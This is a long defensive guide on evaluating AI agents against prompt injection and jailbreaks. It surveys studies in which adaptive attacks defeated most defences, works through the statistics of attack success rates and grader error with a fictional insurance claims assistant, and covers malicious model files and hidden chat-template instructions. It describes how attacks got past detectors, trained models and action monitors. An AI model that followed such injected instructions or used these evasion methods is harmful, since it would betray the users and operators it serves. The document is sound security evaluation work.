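The fixed-attack column below gives the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack, and a dash marks a defence tested on a different benchmark. The agents used Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the tests of MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted text from the rest | 28% | 99% |
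| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreak examples | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injection examples | – | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injection examples | 5% (2% as first reported) | 96% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | 15% | 90% |
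| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector, sold by Google | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input makes a model fail to repeat a secret key | – | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a dummy request and compares its tool calls | 0% | 89% |

The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the defences. They followed each defence's own test procedure where they could, so the tasks, models and attacks differ. They also deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power, to find out whether each defence could be broken rather than how much computing power that would take. PIGuard, whose 71% may look better than the rest, is also one of the two detectors that cut ordinary task completion to 39%.

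The choice of model can hide a weak defence. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, so any defence tested on that model with that attack would have seemed perfect. The evolutionary search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

Successful attacks against Prompt Sandwiching often presented the malicious task as a step required by the user's request, so repeating the request didn't help. Attacks on the trained models mostly imitated instructions from the system's operator. Detectors missed texts that read like routine office notes, which would be a problem for the insurer because genuine repair estimates also include whom to pay and by when. MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing about the second run. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and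 95% with it, because the attacker could then write an injection that took effect only in the first run.

People still found attacks that the automated search missed. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most submissions failed, so it matters a lot whether a success rate is counted per submission or per scenario. In one scenario with the MELON defence, only 0.4% of submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro worked. Reporting only that figure would have made the defence seem nearly perfect, even though participants had beaten it.

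### What fixed benchmarks are good for

The two benchmarks that appear most often in this work are HarmBench, which tests for jailbreaks, and AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection in agents with tools. HarmBench is a collection of requests for harmful help, such as building weapons or writing phishing emails, and the tester counts how often a model complies. At the insurer, it would be relevant to the colluding claims handler but hardly at all to the white text in a repair estimate. AgentDojo uses 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases.

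A fixed benchmark costs little to run, and anyone can repeat it. The insurer could run the same 629 cases after every software update and investigate if attacks succeeded more often. A bad score is strong evidence that the system is vulnerable, because even an unskilled attacker can use published attacks. A good score is much weaker evidence that it is robust, because attacks better suited to the system might still succeed, as with a classifier that has only resisted an ill-suited gradient attack. Developers also know what is in the benchmark and may have trained against it.

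CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo, and found that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using a random subset of the office tasks. On the tasks they had held back, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, which they weren't written for. In a separate exercise, repeating each of the five attack tasks 25 times raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%.

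AgentDojo is more useful when evaluators keep its scenarios and replace its attacks, as both CAISI and Nasr and colleagues did. The scenarios also need checking. CAISI spent several days making improvements, which included fixing bugs in the default set.

Competitions can supply harder attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which people submitted 1.8 million injection attacks against agents built on 22 leading models. More than 60,000 attacks, or about 3%, made an agent break its policy. The organisers built a benchmark from the results, and its attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against every agent they tested. However, once the benchmark is published, developers can train on it, as they can with any fixed list of attacks.

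### Moving the rule out of the model

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) sorts defences against indirect prompt injection by where they act. Model-level defences change the model through training. Input-level defences filter or rearrange what the model reads. System-level defences enforce rules outside the model, for example by checking each tool call against a policy. All 12 defences in the table above belong to the first two groups or similarly rely on a model's judgement. Two studies from 2026 tested system-level defences, and their results are encouraging but need careful reading.

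*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could make a chatbot leak secrets. The researchers put three invented secrets, such as a database access code, in the system prompt of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of the model attacked it with ten messages per round, drawing on more than 40 strategies and rewriting the most successful messages for up to 500 rounds. The researchers compared nine configurations and sent over 20,000 attacks in all.

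A configuration that screened the user's messages had its first serious leak at round 39. Written security rules lasted until round 49, and tags marking the user's text as data lasted until round 84. Telling the model to rank its system prompt above the user worked until round 247, and placing security rules at both ends of the prompt worked until round 277. After 25 rounds, the configuration with rules at both ends had leaked nothing worse than a fragment of its instructions, so an evaluator who stopped there would have reported a strong defence.

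Output filtering was the only defence that prevented all leaks of the system prompt. Ordinary program code checked each reply for pieces of the prompt and blocked any reply that contained them. There were no leaks in six runs of 5,000 attacks each, whether the filter worked alone or with every other defence.

 (The paper gives the total as 15,000 attacks, although six such runs would make 30,000.)

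The task suits this defence unusually well because a secret is a known string that a program can look for. Deep and colleagues also scored leaks by exact matching, much as the filter did, so their scoring was unlikely to catch a leak that the filter had missed. They acknowledge that both would have overlooked a code that the model spelled out letter by letter or encoded. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends its tools. The insurer can't copy the filter for its payment tool in any case, because a wrongful request to pay €1,950 contains no forbidden string and looks exactly like a legitimate one.

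*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) examines defences that check an agent's actions. One of these, CaMeL, derives a fixed plan from the user's request before any untrusted text can influence it. It also labels each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers, and a conventional program checks the labels before a tool runs. CaMeL's designers reported no successful injections within their threat model. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as much text. Another defence, Progent, checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules. Its designers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

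Narisetty and colleagues object that most such figures come from fixed attacks, which had made the earlier defences look stronger than they were. Nasr and colleagues had left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because an injection can't change a plan the system has already made. The June 2026 protocol is meant to test these designs against adaptive attackers. The attacker knows the policy and may optimise text against it, forge the labels that record where data came from, talk a user into approving an action, or look for side channels. The evaluator records wrongful actions, completed tasks, requests for the user's approval and extra running costs.

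The first results cover one defence, Progent, protecting a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three of AgentDojo's environments:

| Average over three runs | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
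| Attack success, mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed under attack, mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly stopped most of the standard attacks, but many tasks went unfinished and the number of model calls rose about 15-fold. The last column, for the "adaptive" attack, is harder to interpret. That attack was a single handwritten template aimed at the language model that updates Progent's rules, and it did worse overall than the standard attack. The researchers suspect that its milder wording also made the agent less inclined to obey. They attribute the rise in banking to chance because it was within one standard deviation, but the 1.8-point gap is larger than the standard deviation of either figure (0.7 and 1.3), and three runs are too few to tell. The study did not test an attack that used only permitted actions, which is the kind a fraudulent claimant would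 want. The researchers acknowledge this and say that the work has not been peer reviewed. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds tools of this type.

### When the guard can't see the danger

A check on an agent's actions works only if it has the information that shows an action is harmful. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, using agents that browse websites for a user. Their November benchmark places pop-ups on copies of ten real sites. Each looks like an ordinary sign-in notice, human-verification check or permission request, but its button links to a fake login page, a page that grants access, or a harmless file standing in for malware. The link's address is in the page's code but not in a screenshot of the page.

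The researchers tested 10 defence configurations for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. An automated attacker had information on how each defence worked and up to ten attempts per page to reword the pop-up or change its appearance. The screenshot-only agents completed the attacker's goal in an average of 91.87% of runs, and the agents that also received the list did so in 91.99%.

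Those averages are limited evidence of the effect of adaptation, because the original pop-ups already succeeded in 92.0% and 89.3% of runs against undefended agents, and most of the defences hardly lowered that. Adaptation made a large difference where a defence had been effective. SnapGuard, a screenshot detector, had held the success rate against the second kind of agent to 15.9%, mainly because it reacted to how simple the pages looked. After the attacker changed the pages' appearance, the rate rose to 80.6%. All of these agents ran on an 8-billion-parameter model, so the absolute rates may not apply to larger models.

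Zhang and colleagues took pages that had succeeded against one agent and tried them unchanged on agents built from two other models. Average success rates ranged from 83.9% to 94.7%, so the attacker didn't need access to the final target.

They also measured how often stronger protection raises false alarms. DeAction, which checks whether each action fits the user's task, raised them in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with the second kind of agent. The researchers then retrained another detector, WARD, on the benchmark's own attack pages, and attack success fell to zero. But that result covers only the original pages, not new ones that an attacker had adapted to the retrained detector, which also flagged up to 76.7% of harmless pop-ups.

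### How long professional attackers need

Government red teams have begun to publish how much effort their successful attacks took, which is often more useful to a deployer than a success rate alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain malicious requests. According to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable.

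That progress is uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, one of the institute's red-team leads attributes the improvement to developers' effort and investment rather than to more capable models. Developers have concentrated on a few dangerous subjects, which may not include insurance fraud. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) adds a more recent case. The table lists these times alongside the automated results.

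| Target | Effort | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One model's safeguards against biological misuse | About 5 hours | *State of Jailbreaks* |
| The same model's safeguards against other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | *State of Jailbreaks* |
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in May 2026, asked for hacking tips | About 6 hours | The Star |
| GPT-5.4 with secrets in its prompt and no added defence | 10 rounds of ten attacks | Deep and colleagues |
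| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same test | 300 rounds of ten attacks | Deep and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo with no added defence | Median of 13 queries | Nasr and colleagues |
| GPT-5 Mini on AgentDojo with MELON | Median of 110 queries, where the attack succeeded | Nasr and colleagues |

Expert hours may become a poor measure of robustness as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

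CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded against every model, though far more often against some than others, and more capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, but not the reverse. An evaluator with a small budget can therefore start with attacks that have beaten a more resistant model than the deployer's.

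Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent against an adaptive injection tool from the company Gray Swan. Narisetty and colleagues report that the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The model is no longer Anthropic's newest, and it was tested as a coding agent rather than a claims assistant. But the insurer's security claim allows ten versions per insurance claim, so a single-attempt figure from any developer would be the wrong one to quote.

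### Are defences inside the model worth having?

Narisetty and colleagues think that training and filtering can never guarantee safety, because the model still receives instructions and data through a single channel. They quote OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Results so far support their view. Nasr and colleagues also found that combining several detectors didn't solve the problem, though they accept that detectors stop some unskilled attackers.

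A deployer may not need a guarantee if layered defences make an attack require more resources than most attackers will commit. The best evidence for this comes from a test in which Deep and colleagues combined all their defences except the output filter. The combination leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks, and the worst leak scored 0.10 on their scale. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so no secret got out in readable form, whereas each defence alone had let the secrets out within 2,770 attacks. This was one campaign against one model, but it suggests that combining defences can protect better than using one alone.

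Whether the extra work deters attackers depends on how often they can reuse a successful attack. Six hours of expert work may not be worthwhile for one payment of €1,950, but it is if the same wording works on 40 claims or if its author can sell it to other claimants. The transfer results from both CAISI and Zhang and colleagues suggest that such reuse is often possible. Layers are therefore more useful if the insurer also notices repeated wording and can change its defences quickly.

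Permission limits, such as the cap on payments, contain the damage from an attack even if they don't deter attackers. But some tasks require an agent to act on text from strangers. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant that adds meetings mentioned in emails to a calendar, and they regard such tasks as the deepest open problem for this approach. Asking a person to approve each action helps at first, but people who get many requests soon approve them without much thought.

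### The payment tool

The claims assistant has this difficulty because its job is to read a claimant's document and decide whether to pay. A rule that allows payments only to the policyholder's account would stop an outsider from collecting on a forged invoice, but not a dishonest policyholder, since the money would go to their own account.

In the hypothetical test, known attacks cause wrongful payments on 2 of the 200 reserved claims, or 1%, within the 2% threshold. After the attackers adapt, they succeed on 22, or 11%. The insurer tries three remedies. For each one, the attackers learn how it works and adapt again before the evaluator counts the wrongful payments.

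| Version | Wrongful payments in 200 attacked claims | Largest payment | Monthly loss, at most, if 50 claims are attacked | Honest claims handled correctly, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release 4.2 as approved | 22 (11%) | €2,000 | €11,000 | 276 |
| With an injection detector | 16 (8%) | €2,000 | €8,000 | 243 |
| With a price limit for each damage grade | 18 (9%) | €600 | €2,700 | 270 |
| With the price limit, and the decision made by ordinary code | 3 (1.5%) | €600 | €450 | 252 |

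The detector lowers the success rate slightly and mishandles 33 more of the 300 honest claims, equivalent to 550 a month. The price limit, a rule on the payment server, caps each payment according to the damage grade. All the test claims involve minor damage, for which the cap is €600. The limit hardly changes how often attacks succeed, but it cuts the possible loss by three quarters.

In the last version, the language model can no longer call the payment tool. It only fills in a form with the garage's registration number, the date and the price of each repair, and a conventional program compares the form with the policy and decides whether to pay. The form has no field for an instruction to treat the claim as approved, but the model can still enter a false price, which accounts for the three remaining payments. The program also refers about 400 more unusual but honest claims to handlers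 each month than before.

Only this version falls below the threshold, but it is a different system from release 4.2, so it needs a new security claim. It also needs a test that combines both kinds of attack, because the price limit depends on the damage grade. A claimant who doctors both the photograph and the estimate could raise the limit before asking for the money.

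## Calculating what attack results support

In the fictional test, the last redesigned version of the claims assistant made wrongful payments on 3 of 200 attacked claims, or 1.5%, which is below the 2% that the security claim allows. But another 200 attacked claims might have produced one wrongful payment or six, so the evaluator needs to work out which true rates could plausibly have produced this result. That range depends on what the evaluator counts as one attack, how similar the attacks are, and how accurately successes were recorded.

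### Attempts, scenarios and budgets

The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios (here, attacked claims) in which the attacker succeeds at least once. This second rate rises with the number of attempts, so an evaluator should always report it with k, the maximum number of attempts allowed per scenario.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are also independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

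P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Published comparisons often mix single-attempt success rates with rates over many attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, but allowed the rival one response per request and its own method 392. With 392 independent tries, a method with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once 98% of the time. The researchers also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. An earlier study had recorded 31% success with one response per request, but 50 responses per request at a high randomness setting gave 83%. An evaluator who reports a jailbreak's success rate within k attempts should therefore also report the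 rate for k attempts without the jailbreak.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Single attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have been 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. This is probably because scenarios differ in difficulty, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones. In an extreme case, an average success rate of 1% per attempt could mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others. A hundred attempts on each scenario would then still succeed in only 1% of scenarios.

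An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect on the rate. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts an entire adaptive attack as one trial with a fixed budget, because the attack's steps depend on each other. The insurer's evaluator should likewise count wrongly paid claims over all ten versions, rather than test one version and apply the formula to the result.

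### When no attack succeeds

Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. The true success rate could still be 1%, since 300 failures in a row would then happen 0.99^300, or 4.9%, of the time. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the bound is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. To get the bound below 0.1%, an evaluator needs 2,995 attempts without a success. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes the same calculation for false alarms in a text detector.

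The bound means that if evaluators repeated such tests many times, at least 95% of the bounds they calculated would be at or above the true rate. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. The 95% figure holds only if evaluators fix the number of attempts beforehand. Evaluators who stop as soon as the results look good need a different method.

Finding no failures in a test is weak evidence that a model has no rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a model that produces no harmful response to 520 prompts. This would happen about 59% of the time if the model's harm rate were 0.1% and 77% of the time if it were 0.05%, so the result barely helps distinguish the two rates. A harm rate of 1% is easier to detect, since 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5%.

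### Attempts that resemble each other

If the 300 attempts are ten versions of each of 30 claims, they contain less information than attempts on 300 different claims. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which for groups of equal size is approximately:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of attempts per scenario, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between attempts on the same scenario. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to a 1965 work on survey sampling by Leslie Kish. The effective sample size is the total number of attempts divided by the design effect, and it replaces n in the zero-success formula. This is an approximation, but it is much better than ignoring the correlation.

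| Correlation, with ten attempts on each of 30 scenarios | Design effect | Effective attempts | 95% upper bound after no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 30 | 9.5% |

A correlation of 0.2 is plausible. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied how often language models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 among the 20 answers to each prompt. As a result, its 2,400 answers gave only about as much information as 407 independent ones. The correlation could be different in attack data.

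The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a test with no successes, because every outcome is the same. The estimate has to come from other data, such as the insurer's development claims or an earlier release that did fail, and even then it may be poor. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations of medical trials in which pilot studies were usually too small to estimate this kind of correlation well. The evaluator can more safely report the bound for several plausible correlations, as in the table, or treat each scenario as a single observation.

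The scenarios are also a sample. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The insurer cares about the wider population, because fraudsters will write new claims, and the interval for that accuracy is wider. NIST asks evaluators to state which accuracy they are estimating and what they assume. It also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which separate differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. The demonstration used 22 AI models on three ordinary benchmarks, so it supports the general approach but not any particular number for attacks. A draft of NIST's companion guide to running automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, was open for comment until 31 March 2026.

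### Correcting for the grader

The dummy payment tool logs each request, so counting wrongful payments takes little judgement. Jailbreak tests are harder to score, and evaluators usually use another language model to do it.

Suppose the evaluator tests whether a colluding handler can get the model to draft false invoices. An automated grader marks 60 of 1,000 responses as successes, or 6%. On responses that people had already labelled, it caught 90% of the real successes (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 97% of the failures (its specificity). The observed rate mixes real successes with false alarms:

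observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) ≈ 3.4%

So about 31 of the 60 flagged responses are real successes and 29 are false alarms. The correction dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity as well as in the test itself.

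That interval can be wide. If people labelled 100 successes and 200 failures to measure the grader's accuracy, the variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives a range of roughly 0.3% to 6.6% for the true rate. With 1,000 labelled failures, the range narrows to about 1.4% to 5.5%. Labelling more successes would hardly help, because at low success rates most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first, then using the error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

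For a test of this size, checking results directly is probably better. A person reads all 60 flagged responses and a random 300 of the other 940. If the 60 include 31 real successes and the 300 include none, the grader missed at most about 1% of the 940, or nine responses. The true success rate among these 1,000 responses is then between 3.1% and about 4%. If the sample of 300 includes a success, the evaluator should read more of the unflagged responses.

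The formula also fails in some cases. With 97% specificity, any observed rate below 3% gives a negative estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of transactions in which the grader flagged nothing but people confirmed 23 defects. No correction could have recovered those defects.

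Graders make enough errors to affect attack results. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four graders with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier built for the job caught 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged were not harmful. Three general chat models caught 65%, 17% and 6%. These were small models with untuned instructions, so larger ones may well do better.

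An automated grader that is accurate on ordinary responses may be less accurate on responses produced under attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), people checked 6,642 responses that an automated grader had flagged during attacks and judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. A grader that only looked for refusal phrases put the attack's success rate at 96.0%, while a language model with detailed instructions put it at 2.7%. For one target model, 31 of 50 responses merely translated the request back into English.

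False alarms also accumulate with repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 3% of failed attacks as successes and checks ten responses to each request, it will flag at least one response for about 26% of requests even if every attack fails, assuming its errors are independent. The evaluator should therefore confirm flagged responses before counting successful scenarios. Asking the same grader again is a poor way to confirm them. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

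### The attacks nobody tried

All these intervals apply only to the attacks that the evaluator ran. They account for chance in the choice of scenarios and in the model's responses, but not for the possibility of a better attack. In CAISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the old attack had an 11% success rate, while new attacks achieved 81%. Running the old attack more times would have measured its success rate more precisely, but would not have shown that other attacks could do better.

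Small changes to an attack can also change which requests it succeeds on. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran an automated jailbreak method with three instruction templates. Against one model, the best template succeeded on 69% of requests, but at least one of the three succeeded on 88%.

A failed attack is more reassuring if it usually breaks weak systems and seldom breaks sound ones. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones. If it failed, that would be as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results from benchmark prompts testing for a harm that occurs once in a thousand prompts. Nobody has measured such rates for real campaigns, but an evaluator can at least show that the attacks worked on a comparable system with no defences.

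### Measuring the attacker's effort

A success rate at one budget doesn't show whether the attacker needed two tries or two hundred. The simplest remedy is to report the attacker's average effort per success, which can be measured in queries, hours or money. *TRACE* (2026) calculates this by dividing the attacker's average effort per scenario by the success rate. Comparing the result with the same figure for the undefended system shows how much effort the defence adds.

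*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker should expect to spend to find a reusable jailbreak, one that works on a set share of requests in a subject area. This is closer to the insurer's problem, but the estimate assumes the attacker tries candidates from a given pool, and a better pool would lower the cost.

An attacker-effort curve plots the share of scenarios broken against the effort spent. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) draws these curves with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until a patient dies or relapses. Survival analysis includes attacks that ran out of budget before succeeding, which an average over successful attacks would leave out.

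The curve often rises early. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an automated attack called TAP refined its prompts step by step. The first step produced 247 of its 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1, and from the third step on, each step added far fewer. A flat curve suggests that more of the same attack would achieve little, but a different attack might still produce more successes.

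### Results for the claims assistant

The invented results below show how many attacked claims led to a wrongful payment. The attackers stopped working on a claim once an attack succeeded, and a person confirmed every success. The intervals treat the 200 claims as independent.

| Measure | Release 4.2 | Version with the price limit and ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| Within one submission | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | 0 of 200 |
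| Within three submissions | 16 of 200 (8%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Within ten submissions | 22 of 200 (11%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |
| 95% interval for ten submissions | 7% to 16% | 0.3% to 4.3% |
| Submissions per wrongful payment | 84 | 662 |
| Compared with the 2% threshold | Above it | Undecided |

The redesigned version seems to require about eight times as many submissions per successful attack, but with only three successes, the true average could be anywhere from about 230 to 3,200. To show a rate below 2% with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need either 149 fresh claims with no wrongful payment or 386 with no more than three, and it should choose between these plans before starting. The earlier photograph test is also inconclusive, because its 26 wrong grades in 491 give an interval of 3.6% to 7.6%, which includes the 5% threshold.

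The result for release 4.2 is clear enough to report. The evaluator has to mention that the testers knew how the defences worked, because the claimant in the security claim knows less and might succeed less often. The table justifies this sentence:

> Attackers who knew the system's defences and could submit up to ten versions of each claim obtained wrongful payments from release 4.2 on 22 of 200 attacked claims (11%, 95% interval 7% to 16%). This is above the agreed 2%. These figures apply to the attacks tried, and a better attack could succeed more often.

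## Inspecting model files before they are loaded

Attack tests on the claims assistant would not expose a password-stealing program hidden in one of its model files, so an evaluator also examines the files before any ordinary machine loads them. The fictional insurer has two model files. The contractor delivered the damage classifier as a file for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The insurer downloaded the volunteer's 4-bit language model from Hugging Face as a GGUF file, a common format for running language models on one's own computers.

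### How a model repository can run code

A model repository holds weights, configuration files, documentation and sometimes scripts. Several of these can make a computer execute code, though people tend to treat them all as data.

The best-known risk is pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python follows them when it loads the file. Most instructions do routine work, such as filling a list, but others can import an installed function, call it, or alter something in the running program. Whoever writes the file can therefore run commands on the computer of anyone who loads it, before the model processes any input. PyTorch files usually contain pickle data inside an archive. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based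 models in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Some models also need Python code that the standard libraries lack, so their makers include it in the repository. The `trust_remote_code` setting in Hugging Face's Transformers and Diffusers libraries controls whether the loader may run this code, and it is off by default. The loader also acts on the contents of configuration files, although these look more harmless because they mostly list values such as vocabulary size.

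A chat template is a small program that runs before every reply and arranges the conversation into the exact text the model receives. GGUF files carry the template in their metadata, while other formats keep it in a separate file. The security researcher Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that common GGUF software runs templates in a restricted engine, which blocks the classic ways of reaching the operating system. But a template can still add instructions that the user never sees. At the insurer, a template could add an instruction to pay any claim that mentions a particular garage, which would have the effect of a prompt injection without a doctored document. Almost nobody inspects these templates, according to the abstract of a November talk at a conference of the software-security organisation OWASP (2026).

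### What safetensors and GGUF prevent

Safetensors and GGUF store a model as data in a fixed layout. The file contains tensors, which are the arrays of numbers that make up the weights, and a header describing them. Neither format has instructions for importing or calling functions, so both avoid the main danger of pickle.

The safetensors loader rejects a file unless the declared tensors fill it exactly, but GGUF software reads the parts of the file that the header points to and ignores everything after the last tensor. An attacker can therefore append a whole program to a GGUF file without affecting the model. The program does nothing until something else extracts and starts it.

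| Risk | Pickle | GGUF | Safetensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands run when the weights load | Possible | Prevented, unless the loader has a flaw | Prevented, unless the loader has a flaw |
| A program hidden after the weights | Possible | Possible | Prevented, because the loader rejects the file |
| A harmful chat template | Possible, in a separate file | Possible, inside the model file | Possible, in a separate file |
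| A harmful script or configuration file beside the weights | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| A backdoor in the weights themselves | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A supplier that uses only safetensors has therefore ruled out only the first two risks. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) concludes that no file format can guarantee safe loading. The paper reports several previously unknown flaws that let attackers run code through frameworks that advertise security settings. Users surveyed for the paper considered such settings trustworthy despite these flaws.

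### Loaders that bypassed their own safeguard

According to The Hacker News, the security company Zafran showed in 2026 that three flaws in Diffusers, a library for image and video models, could let custom code run even when users left `trust_remote_code` off. The loader checked a repository for custom code during one request and downloaded the files in a second. If code appeared only in the second request, the loader ran it. The maintainers fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released in early May. For people who can't update, they recommend searching a downloaded copy for unexpected Python files before loading it.

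Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* reports that a single entry in a configuration file could make the Transformers library fetch code from another repository and run it without a warning. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0, in March 2026. Pluto Security, a vendor, says the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only where the optional kernels package was installed. The record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. An evaluator needn't settle the disagreement, because the remedy in either case is to upgrade.

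Nearly three months after the fix, Pluto Security still counted 7 to 8 million downloads a week of affected versions, about 23% of the total. A second Transformers flaw, recorded in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), involved LightGlue, an image-matching model. When Transformers 5.2.0 loaded the model, a value in the repository's configuration file overrode the user's setting.

A scan of the weights would have missed all of these attacks, since the weights could be genuine. An evaluator who records that `trust_remote_code` was off should also record the library versions.

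### Malicious repositories found in 2026

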